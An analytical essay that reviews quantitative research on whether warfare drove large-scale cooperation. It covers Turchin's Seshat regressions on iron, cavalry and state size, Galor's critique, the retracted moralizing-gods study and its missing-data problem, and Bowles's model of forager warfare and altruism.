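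next Scale = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale − 0.04 Scale² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav + random error

Agri is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common. IronCav is 0 for a region with neither iron nor cavalry, and 2 for a region with both. The squared term slows growth as states become larger, so Scale tends towards an equilibrium. The equation has no term for military technology.

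Take a region with a yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare where people have farmed for 4,000 years. The equilibrium follows in three steps.

1. Farming contributes 0.15 + 0.08. Setting next Scale equal to Scale and ignoring the random error gives 0.04 Scale² − 0.2 Scale + 0.01 − 0.16 IronCav = 0.
2. With no iron or cavalry, the stable solution is about 4.95, which corresponds to roughly 90,000 people.
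3. With both, it is about 6.24, or roughly 1.7 million people.

The arrival of iron and cavalry therefore makes the typical state about 20 times as large. In a region that already has both, raising the crop yield from one to two tonnes per hectare slightly more than doubles the typical state's size.

Scale rises gradually, reaching about 5.86 four centuries after iron and cavalry arrive, when the state is roughly eight times its original size. This agrees with the history that Turchin and colleagues describe, in which empires of up to three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major part of Eurasia. The largest empires then stayed at about that size for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder.

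These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. If the 1.2 in the equation was rounded from 1.15, the equilibrium without iron and cavalry is 3.7 and their arrival multiplies size by about 35. If it was rounded from 1.25, the equilibrium is 6.2 and the multiplier is about 13. Rounding affects the predicted size of any particular state, but not the direction of the effect.

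The polities are also not fully independent cases, because iron and cavalry spread across Africa and Eurasia in overlapping waves and neighbouring regions acquired them for the same reasons. Anything else that spread through these regions in the same centuries could produce a similar pattern. The study includes some obvious candidates, such as money, writing and moralizing religion, but they predicted the outcome less well than iron and cavalry did.

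### Do the military variables measure war?

The study uses military technology as a proxy for the intensity of war, on the grounds that people buy expensive armour and build walls when their neighbours threaten them. It has no direct measure of how often or how fiercely societies fought. The researchers tried to collect one by defining 17 indicators of how much harm war did, but found too little evidence to use them in the main analysis.

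The proxy combines 46 yes-or-no questions about weapons, armour, projectiles, fortifications, metals and transport animals. A society may score highly because it faces dangerous enemies or because it can organize mines, workshops and building crews. Turchin and colleagues write that they want to capture "levels of cooperative investment in strengthening the group's military preparedness". If the proxy does capture this, it partly measures the cooperation it is meant to explain.

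The outcome measures also include military items. Professional soldiers and professional officers are two of the 11 items in governance, and the army is one of the three hierarchies that make up the hierarchy measure. It is therefore not very surprising that societies with many kinds of weapons later have more ranks and more professional soldiers. Scale offers a cleaner test because it contains no military items, and it is the only outcome on which military technology had no significant effect.

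One of the two defences that Turchin and colleagues offer for the proxy is that, in polities with good records, military technology and the harm done by war have a correlation above 0.9. This supports the claim that well-armed societies lived in dangerous surroundings. It does not show that danger made them well organized, since good organization could raise both the number of weapons and the harm that armies did. The check also covers only those polities, which may not be typical.

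The second defence addresses the possibility of reverse causation, that large and well-organized states acquired better weapons faster than others. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of regression to test what predicts military technology. Neither the size of a polity nor the sophistication of its institutions had a consistent positive effect. The main predictors were the earlier level of military technology, the spread of iron and cavalry, world population, related languages and closeness to the Silk Routes, the overland trade routes across Eurasia. Farming had a weak effect. If these results are right, the link between weapons and later institutions is harder to explain by reverse causation.

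The 2021 result also raises a difficulty for the 2022 study, whose 17 predictors do not include closeness to the Silk Routes. Merchants and travellers on these routes carried crops, techniques and ideas about government as well as weapons. Some of the apparent effect of military technology may therefore be an effect of contact with other societies, which could spread institutions by imitation instead of conquest.

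The case for iron and cavalry is better. Stateless people on the western steppe invented mounted warfare, and even China needed great effort to obtain enough horses. When cavalry reached a region therefore depended largely on the region's distance from the steppe. In the Americas, horses arrived only with the Spanish, which provides a long period without cavalry for comparison.

But iron and horses did more than change warfare. *Rise of the war machines* mentions that iron axes helped people clear forests, that iron ploughshares raised output, and that horses improved transport and farming. The 2022 study controls for crop yield, which should capture part of the benefit of better ploughs but would not capture the benefit of clearing more land, since yield is output per hectare. Turchin and colleagues could not separate the effects of iron and cavalry in the regressions. They suspect that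 cavalry mattered more, because the delay between iron and the first very large empires varied much more from region to region than the delay between cavalry and those empires.

Horses also let rulers send messages, officials and troops over longer distances, and this alone could enlarge a state. Turchin and colleagues similarly argue that the Aztecs, despite having effective weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres mainly because they had to move troops and supplies on foot.

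Another of their examples is Hawaii, where four or more chiefdoms ruled the islands before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the whole archipelago. This is good evidence that military technology can enlarge a state, but weaker evidence for cultural group selection, because guns may explain Kamehameha's victory even if his followers were no more cooperative than their rivals.

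The regressions have the same limitation. They show that states became larger or acquired new institutions after iron and cavalry arrived, but not how. Cooperative polities may have conquered divided ones, as Turchin argues. Rulers may also have copied their neighbours' institutions, or forced their own subjects to pay for a larger army. All three processes would raise the same scores, but only conquest and copying are cultural group selection.

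### The Great Holocene Transformation and Galor's critique

Turchin brought this work together in a September 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, which applies his theory of competition between societies to the whole Holocene, roughly the last 10,000 years. He says this competition produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions and ideologies that encourage people to help one another. He admits that the underlying theory "continues to be controversial".

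The economist Oded Galor responded in an essay, *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (Galor 2026). He calls Turchin's theory "rigorous and insightful" and accepts that war helped expand cooperation in some societies. But he argues that the Seshat evidence cannot show that war caused people to cooperate, and that war cannot explain why some societies united under attack while others fell apart.

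Galor first objects that Turchin does not measure cooperation directly. Centralized government, tax revenue and territory are only proxies that may go together with it. Galor adds that those who cooperated were often a ruling coalition that mobilized everyone else through coercion and hierarchy. On this view, an empire may depend on strong loyalty among a few thousand nobles and soldiers, and on fear among millions of peasants. Seshat's outcomes cannot distinguish such an empire from one whose subjects willingly support it.

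Galor also argues that the causation may run the other way. Societies that cooperate well can raise armies more easily, so they are more likely to go to war and to win. Measuring war a century before the outcome does not solve this problem, because cooperative habits can last for many centuries. Suppose one people is much more cooperative than another throughout a long period, and this leads it to fight more wars in 500 BCE and to have a better administration in 400 BCE. The earlier wars would then be correlated with the better administration without having caused it.

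The 2022 regressions partly address this problem because they control for the state of the administration in 500 BCE, including any good institutions that cooperation had already produced by then. But institutions are an imperfect measure of cooperation. Cooperative habits that this measure misses may still correlate with a people's military technology, which would then appear to cause the later improvement.

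Galor concludes that no one can identify the effect of war without a natural experiment, an event that exposed some societies to war regardless of how cooperative they were. Turchin and colleagues believe the spread of mounted warfare is one. Galor argues that outside shocks don't solve the problem, because even conflicts triggered by droughts or invasions depend on how cooperative a society already was.

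This seems too strong for cavalry. Cooperation among the Egyptians can have had little influence on when people on the distant steppe learned to fight on horseback. Distance from the steppe therefore provides more credible evidence than military technology in general, although horses and iron also affected things other than war.

Galor also raises the problem of survivorship bias. Societies that lasted left more records than those that war destroyed, so the records may overrepresent cases in which war coincided with strong institutions. Seshat's sampling reduces this bias because researchers follow a region through successive polities, including those that later collapsed. It cannot remove the bias entirely, since short-lived or destroyed societies leave little for archaeologists to find.

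Turchin expects war to eliminate badly organized societies, so his theory predicts that the survivors will be well organized. But even if war destroyed cooperative and uncooperative societies at the same rate, the survivors might still look well organized, because only organized societies leave good records. Testing the theory properly would require data on which societies disappeared.

### Galor's two layers

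Galor proposes that cooperation developed in two layers. The first consists of habits that people formed as they adapted to their surroundings, long before large states or sustained warfare. He argues that hunter-gatherer life was precarious nearly everywhere, so most groups learned to share food and risk. Societies grew more different after farming spread, because different habits worked well in different environments.

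He emphasizes four of these habits: thinking about the future, restraint, aversion to losses and investment in children. Where crops could produce many calories, families who put off consumption to plant and store did well. Where bad weather struck a whole region at once, families could not count on help from nearby areas, and those who avoided large losses were more likely to survive. Where farming began early, markets and trade developed sooner, and parents who taught their children skills prospered. Families passed these habits on, and other people copied them.

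The second layer is war, hierarchy and the growing need for public works, which Galor thinks expanded cooperation where the foundation was strong. Where it was weak, war deepened divisions or led to collapse, and rulers had to rely on force. If so, war explains how cooperation grew from villages to empires in some places, but not where the willingness to cooperate came from.

This account fits the fact that war sometimes unites societies and sometimes breaks them up. But Galor also lacks a direct measure of cooperation in ancient societies, and his essay presents no new test of the two layers. Some of the habits he lists are not necessarily connected with cooperation. A patient farmer may store grain only for his own family, and a person who fears losses may refuse to risk anything for others.

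Some modern evidence suggests that such habits can last. Galor cites work that links people's aversion to losses today to the historical climate of their ancestors' homelands, even among the children of migrants. This supports the claim that culture can preserve an old adaptation, but it does not show that the adaptation made ancient states more cooperative.

The two theories make different, testable predictions. In the published equation for scale, the arrival of iron and cavalry adds the same amount to next century's Scale in any region. Galor's theory implies a large effect where local conditions had encouraged cooperative habits, and a small or negative effect elsewhere. Currie and colleagues had earlier found that large states were no more common where land had more potential for farming. This does little to support Galor's theory, since crop potential is central to his account of patience.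 But they studied where states were located and did not test whether the effects of war varied from place to place.

### The Inca empire and the steppe confederations

Scheidel's *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) reviews Turchin's book sympathetically. Scheidel mainly regrets that historians ignore this kind of research, and says he does not intend to judge the book's substance. But he does raise the awkward case of the Incas, who built a huge and diverse empire in the Andes without iron or horses. Turchin and colleagues had remarked that the Andes had llamas, which can carry supplies, but Scheidel replies that llamas do "little to account for" such an empire.

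With the farming figures used above and no iron or cavalry, the equation for scale gives an equilibrium of about 90,000 people, or at most 1.6 million with the most favourable rounding of the 1.2. By common estimates, the Incas ruled around ten million. Llamas do not close the gap, because they count towards military technology, which the equation leaves out. The Inca case shows that people can organize a very large state without the military revolution that Turchin considers most important, although one exception does not refute a statistical tendency, and the equation includes random error to allow for exceptions.

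Steppe nomads could assemble large armies with few of the institutions that Seshat counts. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* (2026) criticizes using bureaucracy to test whether a society was a state, and discusses the decimal system by which steppe nomads organized themselves. Seshat codes full-time bureaucrats as absent if officials combine administration with military duties. A nomadic confederation may therefore have a low score for governance even if thousands of its members fight together effectively.

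The same article compares Turchin's conclusions with other databases, particularly the University of Pittsburgh's Chiefdom Datasets Project. It concludes that the data, despite their limitations, support a "complex and variable understanding of state formation", in which different societies acquired the features of states by different routes. Turchin and colleagues, by contrast, described their result as an "unexpectedly simple web of causation". Both could be right, since a few causes may explain the average trend while individual societies depart widely from it.

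### Independent checks

Turchin and his colleagues found that many features of past societies tend to rise and fall together, so that a single dimension captures most of the differences between societies. According to Scheidel, the 2025 book reports that this dimension captures 79% of the variation among 536 polities. The most relevant independent check, *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020), largely replicated Turchin's earlier findings by using a different method to sort societies into clusters based on 51 Seshat variables, though it did not test the causes of growth.

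This regularity makes it harder to identify causes. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin and colleagues, 2020) notes that productive farming, large groups, cities, political hierarchy and inequality often occur together. When possible causes rise together, a regression can't easily separate their effects. Which one appears in the best equation can then depend on small differences in how well researchers measured each. Military equipment, for example, is easier to measure than trust between merchants because it often survives in the ground.

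No independent team appears to have published a rerun of the 2022 regressions, although Turchin and colleagues published the data and code needed for one. *Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin et al., 2020) also describes an archive of the data behind earlier papers. A test on other data would be even more valuable. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in Turchin's field, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

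A rerun could remove soldiers and officers from the measure of governance, add distance from the Silk Routes, and check whether cavalry had the same effect in every kind of environment. Turchin and colleagues call their results tentative and ask for better data on more societies, especially in Africa and the Americas.

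## A study of moralizing gods that was retracted

Seshat's closest measure of a cooperative value is its record of belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used this record to test whether belief in such gods helped societies to grow, and concluded that the belief came after the growth. They retracted the article in 2021, after critics showed that most of the values for belief were missing and that the researchers had treated missing values as evidence that people did not hold the belief. The team has since published revised analyses, and now attributes both large states and moralizing religion mainly to war and farming.

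### The Big Gods hypothesis

Ara Norenzayan set out the Big Gods hypothesis in a 2013 book. He argued that belief in all-seeing gods, who could punish a theft that no person saw, made strangers more willing to cooperate, and that groups with this belief grew and won out over groups without it.

*Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) describes how belief in moralizing gods is supposed to have spread. People first came to believe in spirits because of ordinary habits of mind, such as seeing a purpose in natural events. In some groups, people came to believe that the spirits watched how they treated one another and punished wrongdoing. This belief let those groups hold together in larger numbers, and competition between groups gradually combined the most useful beliefs and practices into organized religions. This would be a clear case of cultural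 group selection. Some versions of the account also include belief in impersonal forces such as karma.

Supporters have also changed the claim over time. In the early version, moralizing gods drove the first growth of large societies. In a later version, they were one of several things that helped already large societies consolidate and keep growing. Evidence that the gods appeared late would count against the early version much more than the later one.

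Belief in a punishing god is not quite a cooperative value. A merchant who is honest because he fears a god resembles one who fears a court, except that fear of a god also works when nobody is watching. Its link with behaviour is also uncertain. Turchin and colleagues note that religious people often report being more helpful, but that studies of what people do have had mixed results. Reminders of secular morality may also be as effective as reminders of religion.

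### The 2019 study

Whitehouse and colleagues used data on 414 polities in 30 regions. They combined 51 variables into a complexity score that ran from 0 for the Early Woodland people of Illinois in about 400 BCE to 1 for Qing China in about 1900. They counted a society as having moralizing gods if its people believed in a high god who enforces human morality, or in any supernatural punishment for unfairness, disloyalty to the group or failure to return favours.

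The researchers found evidence of belief in moralizing gods before colonial rule in 20 of the 30 regions, first in Egypt in about 2800 BCE. For 12 regions, they had complexity scores from both before and after the beliefs appeared. Complexity had risen more than five times as fast before the beliefs appeared as it did afterward, the opposite of what we would expect if moralizing gods help societies to grow.

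In 10 of the 12 regions, moralizing gods appeared within 100 years of the society passing a score of 0.6, which corresponds to about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues suggested that these gods might help hold a diverse empire together after it has formed. They thought ritual played a larger role in the initial growth of states, because rituals standardized by religious authorities appeared on average about 1,100 years before the gods.

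Even with perfect data, the comparison of growth rates would be hard to interpret. Large states tend to grow more slowly than small ones whatever their people believe, so growth could slow after belief in moralizing gods appeared even if that belief helped states grow.

### How missing values became absences

Seshat's researchers had entered "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralizing gods in 490 of the 801 observations, or 61%. In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that the scripts behind the 2019 article changed all of these to "absent". The article did not mention this change. Only one observation in the dataset, from the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, was a known absence of moralizing gods before their first appearance in a region.

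This recoding can produce a false time order. For example, a region's people might have believed in moralizing gods all along but written nothing about them until the fourth century of the record.

| Century | Population | Actual belief | Surviving evidence | Value after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Present | None | Absent |
| 2 | 20,000 | Present | None | Absent |
| 3 | 200,000 | Present | None | Absent |
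| 4 | 1,000,000 | Present | Hymns | Present |
| 5 | 1,200,000 | Present | Hymns | Present |

In the recoded data, the population grows 500-fold before the gods seem to appear and by only a fifth afterwards. A researcher would conclude that large societies give rise to moralizing gods, even though belief never changed. Leaving out the three unknown centuries removes this false result, but both remaining centuries have gods, so we still can't tell whether belief or growth came first. The evidence would look the same if belief had begun in the fourth century.

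Beheim and colleagues reran one of the original analyses with three standard treatments of missing data: dropping the unknown cases, filling them in by sampling from the known ones, and treating presence and absence as equally likely. With each treatment, societies with a complexity score of about 0 were as likely to have moralizing gods as the original analysis had implied for societies at 0.6. Beheim and colleagues also estimated that the gods emerged roughly 960 years before they first appear in the data, which would put them before the main growth in complexity.

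This is stronger evidence against the 2019 conclusion than for the opposite one. In the recoded data, the correlation between missing values and absences was 0.97, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known values were absences. An equation fitted almost entirely to presences will tend to predict presence everywhere, including in small societies that left no records. The third treatment assumes that half of the unknown societies had such gods. The critics seem to have become more cautious. They claimed in the title of their 2019 preprint that "moralizing gods precede complex societies", but in the title of the published article they claimed only that the treatment of missing data determined the conclusions.

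Both sides had already taken positions. Six of the 15 critics, including Norenzayan, had co-written a major statement of the Big Gods hypothesis, and Whitehouse had long argued for the importance of ritual.

### Late records and conquered regions

Evidence about belief is also often missing for small, early societies, because historians mostly learn about a people's gods from texts and these societies rarely wrote any. Beheim and colleagues give the example of Hawaii, where Polynesian ethnography suggests that people believed in supernatural punishment well before contact with Europeans. In the 2019 data, however, Hawaii's moralizing gods first appear when Europeans arrive and write about them.

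Studies of living people also suggest that a lack of evidence for moralizing gods is a poor sign that a society didn't have them. Benjamin Grant Purzycki and his co-authors found that people in a range of societies were more likely than chance to say that local gods care about theft, murder and deceit. Hadza foragers described two of their deities as interested in morality, and the researchers found no sign that this was due to missionaries. But Turchin and colleagues caution that all living societies have been influenced by larger ones, so they are an imperfect guide to the distant past.

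Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They pointed out that writing came before moralizing gods in 9 of the 12 regions, by an average of 400 years, so people had time to record such beliefs if they held them. That is a reasonable reply, but one region may account for much of the average. On the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, writing appears in 2500 BCE, disappears, and returns in 300 BCE together with the first recorded moralizing gods. Early writers also often kept accounts and lists, which contain little about what people thought the gods would punish.

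To see how much late records could matter, Beheim and colleagues moved the gods' first appearance earlier by one century, the smallest unit in the data. With that change, complexity rose faster after the gods appeared than before.

Patrick Savage, who co-led the 2019 study, objected in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019). He wrote that conquest or contact with larger societies brought moralizing gods to six of the 12 regions, so it makes no sense to assume, for example, that Zoroastrianism was in Pakistan a century before the Persian empire that brought it. Dating the gods' arrival 100 years earlier reversed the result in none of the other six regions. Dating it 300 years earlier reversed the result in two, and 500 years earlier in three.

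In their published article, Beheim and colleagues analysed the same six regions together and found no significant difference between growth before and after moralizing gods appeared. When they dated the gods' appearance 300 years earlier, growth was significantly faster afterwards. These results are compatible with Savage's count, because large changes in two regions can outweigh small ones in the other four.

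Savage is right about Zoroastrianism, but an imported religion may have replaced local gods who also punished wrongdoing. Conquest distorts the timing too. As with Rome's annexation of Egypt, the recorded populations of the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain jumped when empires took them over, from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. The 2019 analysis counted these jumps as growth that came before the gods, although the empires and their gods arrived together. If the local people had no moralizing gods, these conquests even fit the Big Gods hypothesis, which predicts that groups with such gods will take over groups without them.

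### The dispute over expert coding

Historians also questioned the data that Seshat did contain. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) compared Seshat with the Database of Religious History, which they work with and in which specialists enter or check the codes. For 12 early polities in the Middle Yellow River Valley, Seshat's codes for religion and ritual agreed with the experts' codes in less than a third of cases.

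They traced many of the problems to Seshat's reliance on research assistants:

- When the 2019 article came out, Seshat's website named no expert checker for 63% of the polities. For another 24%, it credited an expert with checking only one of two sets of variables.
- The site listed one scholar as having checked 49 polities in seven regions. She told the critics that she had taken no part in the coding or checking. (She later became a co-author of the team's revised analysis.)
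- In the Middle Yellow River Valley, 110 codes for religion and ritual rested on only 16 separate observations. Assistants had copied the rest from one period to the next. A remark about ritual under the Shang dynasty served for every later polity up to 1643 CE.

Some of the alleged errors concern when moralizing gods first appeared. The data record a known absence of such gods before their first appearance only in Shang China. That record rests on one expert's opinion, and two other specialists in the historians' database disagree with him. In Susiana, in what is now Iran, the data show no moralizing god until the Persian empire. But Slingerland and colleagues cite hymns and royal curses from almost two thousand years earlier that call on the sun god Shamash to judge or punish people.

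The Seshat team replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2020) that these criticisms rest on "misunderstandings or misrepresentations" of their methods and leave the main findings intact. Savage had already tested the Chinese case and found that dating the moralizing gods back to the Shang made no difference, because Shang China was nearly as complex as its successor and already above the threshold of 0.6. He added that none of the analyses used the codes for ritual frequency in later China. His post does not discuss Susiana, where the proposed correction is much larger.

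The comparison of codes covers one region, and the critics run a competing database, so the figure of less than a third may not apply to Seshat as a whole. The lack of named checkers is a more general problem. The team added more names, saying the website had been out of date, but some of these experts had confirmed only when gods or rituals first appeared in a region.

### The retraction and the revised analyses

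Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their article in July 2021. They accepted that they should have labelled moralizing gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of converting unknown values to zeros during the analysis. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), the team's corrected version of the article, reports that the corrections do not significantly change the main findings.

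Turchin and colleagues, whose analysis also appeared in its final form in 2022, replace the yes-or-no measure of belief with a score based on seven features of a religion. These include whether its main concern is how people treat one another, whether punishment is certain, and whether common people share the belief. A religion with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a religion that lacks three scores 0.125.

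The researchers also changed how they handle gaps in the evidence. They still often infer that a belief was absent, but they now consult a specialist and write down their reason each time. For example, they infer that morality was not the main concern of religion in the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, because no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe had that focus. But they infer from old Indo-European oaths that people there expected supernatural powers to punish oath-breakers. Where they have too little evidence, as for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta, they enter "unknown". Inferring the beliefs of people who lived three thousand years before the first texts is still guesswork, but other historians can now see the reasoning and challenge it.

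In 19 regions, strongly moralizing religion appeared on average about 300 years after polities passed a complexity score that corresponds to about 200,000 people. Turchin and colleagues then used regressions like those in the warfare study to test which factors helped predict moralizing religion a century later. Cavalry and farming had the strongest effects, followed by other military technology and then herding. Neither complexity nor moralizing religion predicted later levels of the other.

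They conclude that large states and moralizing religion go together because war and farming encouraged both. The main results held when they dropped unknown cases instead of inferring absences. They also found no effect on complexity when they counted a religion as moralizing from the first sign of any of the seven features, which moved the start of moralizing religion about 1,000 years earlier on average. In *Big Gods and Big Societies* (2022), Turchin calls this a "decisive rejection" of the theory.

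Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) disagree in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, arguing that problems with the data, the analysis and the causal reasoning make it impossible to test the hypothesis in this way, and that the question remains unresolved. In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin and colleagues reply that their critics ignored hundreds of pages of justifications for the codes and misunderstood the method. The method relies on the order of events, because moralizing gods cannot have caused large societies that came before them.

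That reasoning is sound only if the dates are right. Michael Weissman, a commenter on Turchin's post, pointed out that whether evidence survives depends on the things under study, which could seriously bias the results. Data from many centuries does not solve this problem if evidence of belief consistently appears later than the belief itself.

The claim about war is also more tentative than the rejection of Big Gods. Turchin and colleagues say there is little direct evidence that militarization leads to belief in supernatural punishment, and that the real cause may be some other process that goes along with cavalry and weapons.

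Their explanation is that war favours societies with strong internal cohesion, and that moralizing religion provides it. But if moralizing religion helped societies win wars, it should also predict their later growth, and in the regressions it did not. The religion may have helped states survive without helping them expand. It may also have spread for reasons largely unrelated to group success, such as its appeal to frightened people. So even if the revised results are right, they do not show that groups with moralizing gods outcompeted groups without them.

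### Which faults could affect the warfare regressions

The warfare study avoids the worst fault of the 2019 article, because its researchers did not fill in missing outcomes. But they still recorded weapons as absent when they had no evidence of them. They also estimated other missing predictors, and those estimates are reliable only if societies without records resembled well-recorded societies with similar characteristics, which is hard to check.

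The jumps in size after conquest matter less there, because Turchin's theory predicts that war enlarges states through conquest. But the jumps still give some empires extra weight, since an empire that takes over three sampled regions adds three jumps to the data.

The quality of the codes may be a bigger problem. In the 2019 article, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that assistants needed less supervision for facts about social complexity, and that experts reviewed these later. These facts include the officials, courts and legal codes whose growth the warfare study tries to explain. Random mistakes would mostly weaken the results, so they cannot easily explain an effect as strong as that of iron and cavalry. Copying codes from one period to the next is more harmful, because it makes institutions look more stable than they were and can put changes in the wrong century. Slingerland and colleagues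 compared only the codes for religion and ritual, so their figures do not show how common such errors are in the data on government and war.

Late records probably affect some outcomes more than others. Archaeologists can estimate the size of a population from its settlements, and iron and horse gear leave physical traces. Courts and examinations for officials are much harder to detect without texts. If a region began to write only after cavalry arrived, its old courts would look new, and cavalry could appear to have caused them in the regression. The link between cavalry and the size of states is less open to this error than the link between cavalry and systems of government.

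## Warfare among foragers and small farming societies

The Seshat studies look for the effects of selection between groups in the history of large states. Other researchers have directly estimated what this selection depends on: how often groups destroyed one another, how much neighbouring groups differed, and how much cooperators gave up. They study foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, and small herding and farming societies without a government. People lived as foragers for most of the human past, so if war shaped an inherited tendency to cooperate, it probably did so among foragers.

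The estimates suggest that war could have spread cooperation that requires personal sacrifice, and much more easily through customs than through genes. Researchers still disagree about how much ancient foragers fought and how much neighbouring groups differed, and the size of those differences matters more than the number of deaths.

### How costly altruism could be

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) asked whether foragers fought enough for altruism to spread. He assumed that the group with more altruists was more likely to win a war, then calculated the greatest sacrifice altruists could make without dying out.

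Bowles, an economist, collected estimates of the share of deaths caused by war, 15 from ancient burials and eight from written reports on more recent foragers. The average was 14% in each set. Individual estimates range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia, and eight of the 15 burial estimates are 8% or lower.

The calculation has four steps:

1. In each generation, a group has a probability k of fighting a decisive war. The loser disappears, and the winner takes its territory and splits into two groups.
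2. Half of the groups in such wars lose, so the share of deaths due to war, δ, is half of k. If δ is 0.14, k is 0.28.
3. The constant λ_A measures how much altruists help their group to win. Bowles mostly sets it to 2, which means that a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins 60% of the time.
4. The greatest cost at which altruism can still spread is c* = 2kλ_A × [F / (1 − F) + 1/n].

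The cost is a fraction of an average person's reproductive success. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of people in one generation of a group. The formula includes 1/n because altruists share in the victories they help to win. In a very large group, this term is close to zero.

Bowles found 18 estimates of F for forager populations, with a median of 0.075. Using that median, a war death rate of 14% and very large groups, c* is about 0.09, which means altruism could spread even if altruists lost about 9% of their reproductive success.

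For comparison, he imagined warriors who have a 20% chance of dying in each war their group wins. In a lost war everyone dies, whether or not they fought. The disadvantage of being such a warrior is 0.2δ, or 0.028. Without competition between groups, a disadvantage of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in just 150 generations.

The estimate of F matters most for willingness to fight. With λ_A at 2 and very large groups, c* equals 8δ × F / (1 − F), and the warrior's cost is 0.2δ. Both are proportional to the death rate, δ, so it cancels out. Willingness to fight spreads if F is above about 0.024, whether war kills 3% of people or 30%, although a lower death rate slows the change. The death rate matters more for altruism with a fixed peacetime cost, such as sharing food to keep the group strong. With F at 0.075, altruism that costs 0.03 spreads only if war kills at least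 4.6% of people.

Bowles takes 26 as the size of one generation in an alliance of three bands. In a group that small, the altruistic warrior's own share of the gains is 0.31δ, which is more than the warrior loses by fighting. Fighting would then benefit the warrior and would not be altruism by Bowles's definition, so the result for large groups is the fairer test.

Bowles admits that nobody can measure λ_A for foragers. If it were 1 instead of 2, F would have to be about 0.048 for willingness to fight to spread. He also converts all deaths in war into an equivalent number of wars of annihilation, although he thinks most fighting among foragers was intermittent, with occasional casualties. If both sides lose a few people in each raid and neither loses its land, the same number of deaths produces much less selection between groups. But counting deaths leaves out the children that survivors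 of a defeat never have because they lost their land.

### Genetic and cultural differences between neighbours

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (2009), Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath challenged Bowles's figure for F. They compared genetic differences between neighbouring countries with cultural differences, using data on attitudes and beliefs from the World Values Survey. The cultural differences were more than ten times as large.

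Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the ratios of group benefit to individual cost that altruism would need to spread: 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. These ratios count the group's benefit after subtracting the altruist's cost. In the condition F > c/b, b is the benefit before that subtraction, so the thresholds for b/c become about 15 and 312, which correspond to an F of 0.066 for culture and 0.0032 for genes.

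For a habit of helping the group to spread as a custom, a person who gives up one day's food has to create at least 15 days' food for the group as a whole. For the habit to spread through genes, the person has to create more than 300 days' food. Few acts outside war could be that productive.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) measures cultural differences among four herding peoples in northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. It also cites a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The table converts each estimate of F into 1/F, the benefit a cooperator must create for each unit they lose by cooperating.

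| Groups compared | What differs | F | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager populations (Bowles, median) | Genes | 0.075 | 13 |
| Seven Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, Australia (Bowles) | Genes | 0.040 | 25 |
| Neighbouring countries (Bell and colleagues, median) | Genes | 0.0032 | 312 |
| Congolese ethnic groups (largest value) | Genes | 0.002 | 500 |
| Neighbouring countries (Bell and colleagues, median) | Culture | 0.066 | 15 |
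| Kenyan ethnic groups (Handley and Mathew) | Culture | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |
| Clans and territorial sections within those groups (Handley and Mathew) | Culture | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |

The genetic estimates differ by a factor of almost 40, and the case for genetic selection depends on which one applies to ancient foragers. With an F of 0.0032, Bowles's formula for large groups gives a c* of 0.0036, only about an eighth of the warrior's cost. Bell and colleagues accept that ancient groups were smaller than modern nations, so chance would have made them differ more. But they doubt that neighbouring groups reached an F of 0.076, the figure Bowles used in earlier work. Handley and Mathew note that other researchers have also criticized that figure as inflated.

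Chimpanzees pose a further problem for the genetic argument. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* cites a finding that chimpanzee groups differ genetically about as much as human groups do. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* treats such similarities as a challenge to the idea that war made humans unusually altruistic. If war and genetic differences between groups were enough to explain human cooperation, we would expect chimpanzees to cooperate as much as humans. One possible answer is that cooperation is more beneficial once it is common, so two species in similar conditions could settle at different levels of cooperation.

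The cultural estimates are more favourable, but they average over many beliefs. Selection depends on how much groups differ in the particular custom that helps them compete. Neighbouring groups may disagree about marriage but have the same rules about sharing food, or the reverse.

### Altruism combined with hostility to outsiders

Bowles's 2009 calculation takes war as given. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) also tried to explain why groups fight. They simulated a population in which people could be altruistic or not, and tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. They use the term "parochial altruists" for people who are both altruistic and hostile to outsiders. These people practise an extreme form of parochial cooperation, since they risk their lives to attack outsiders on behalf of their own group.

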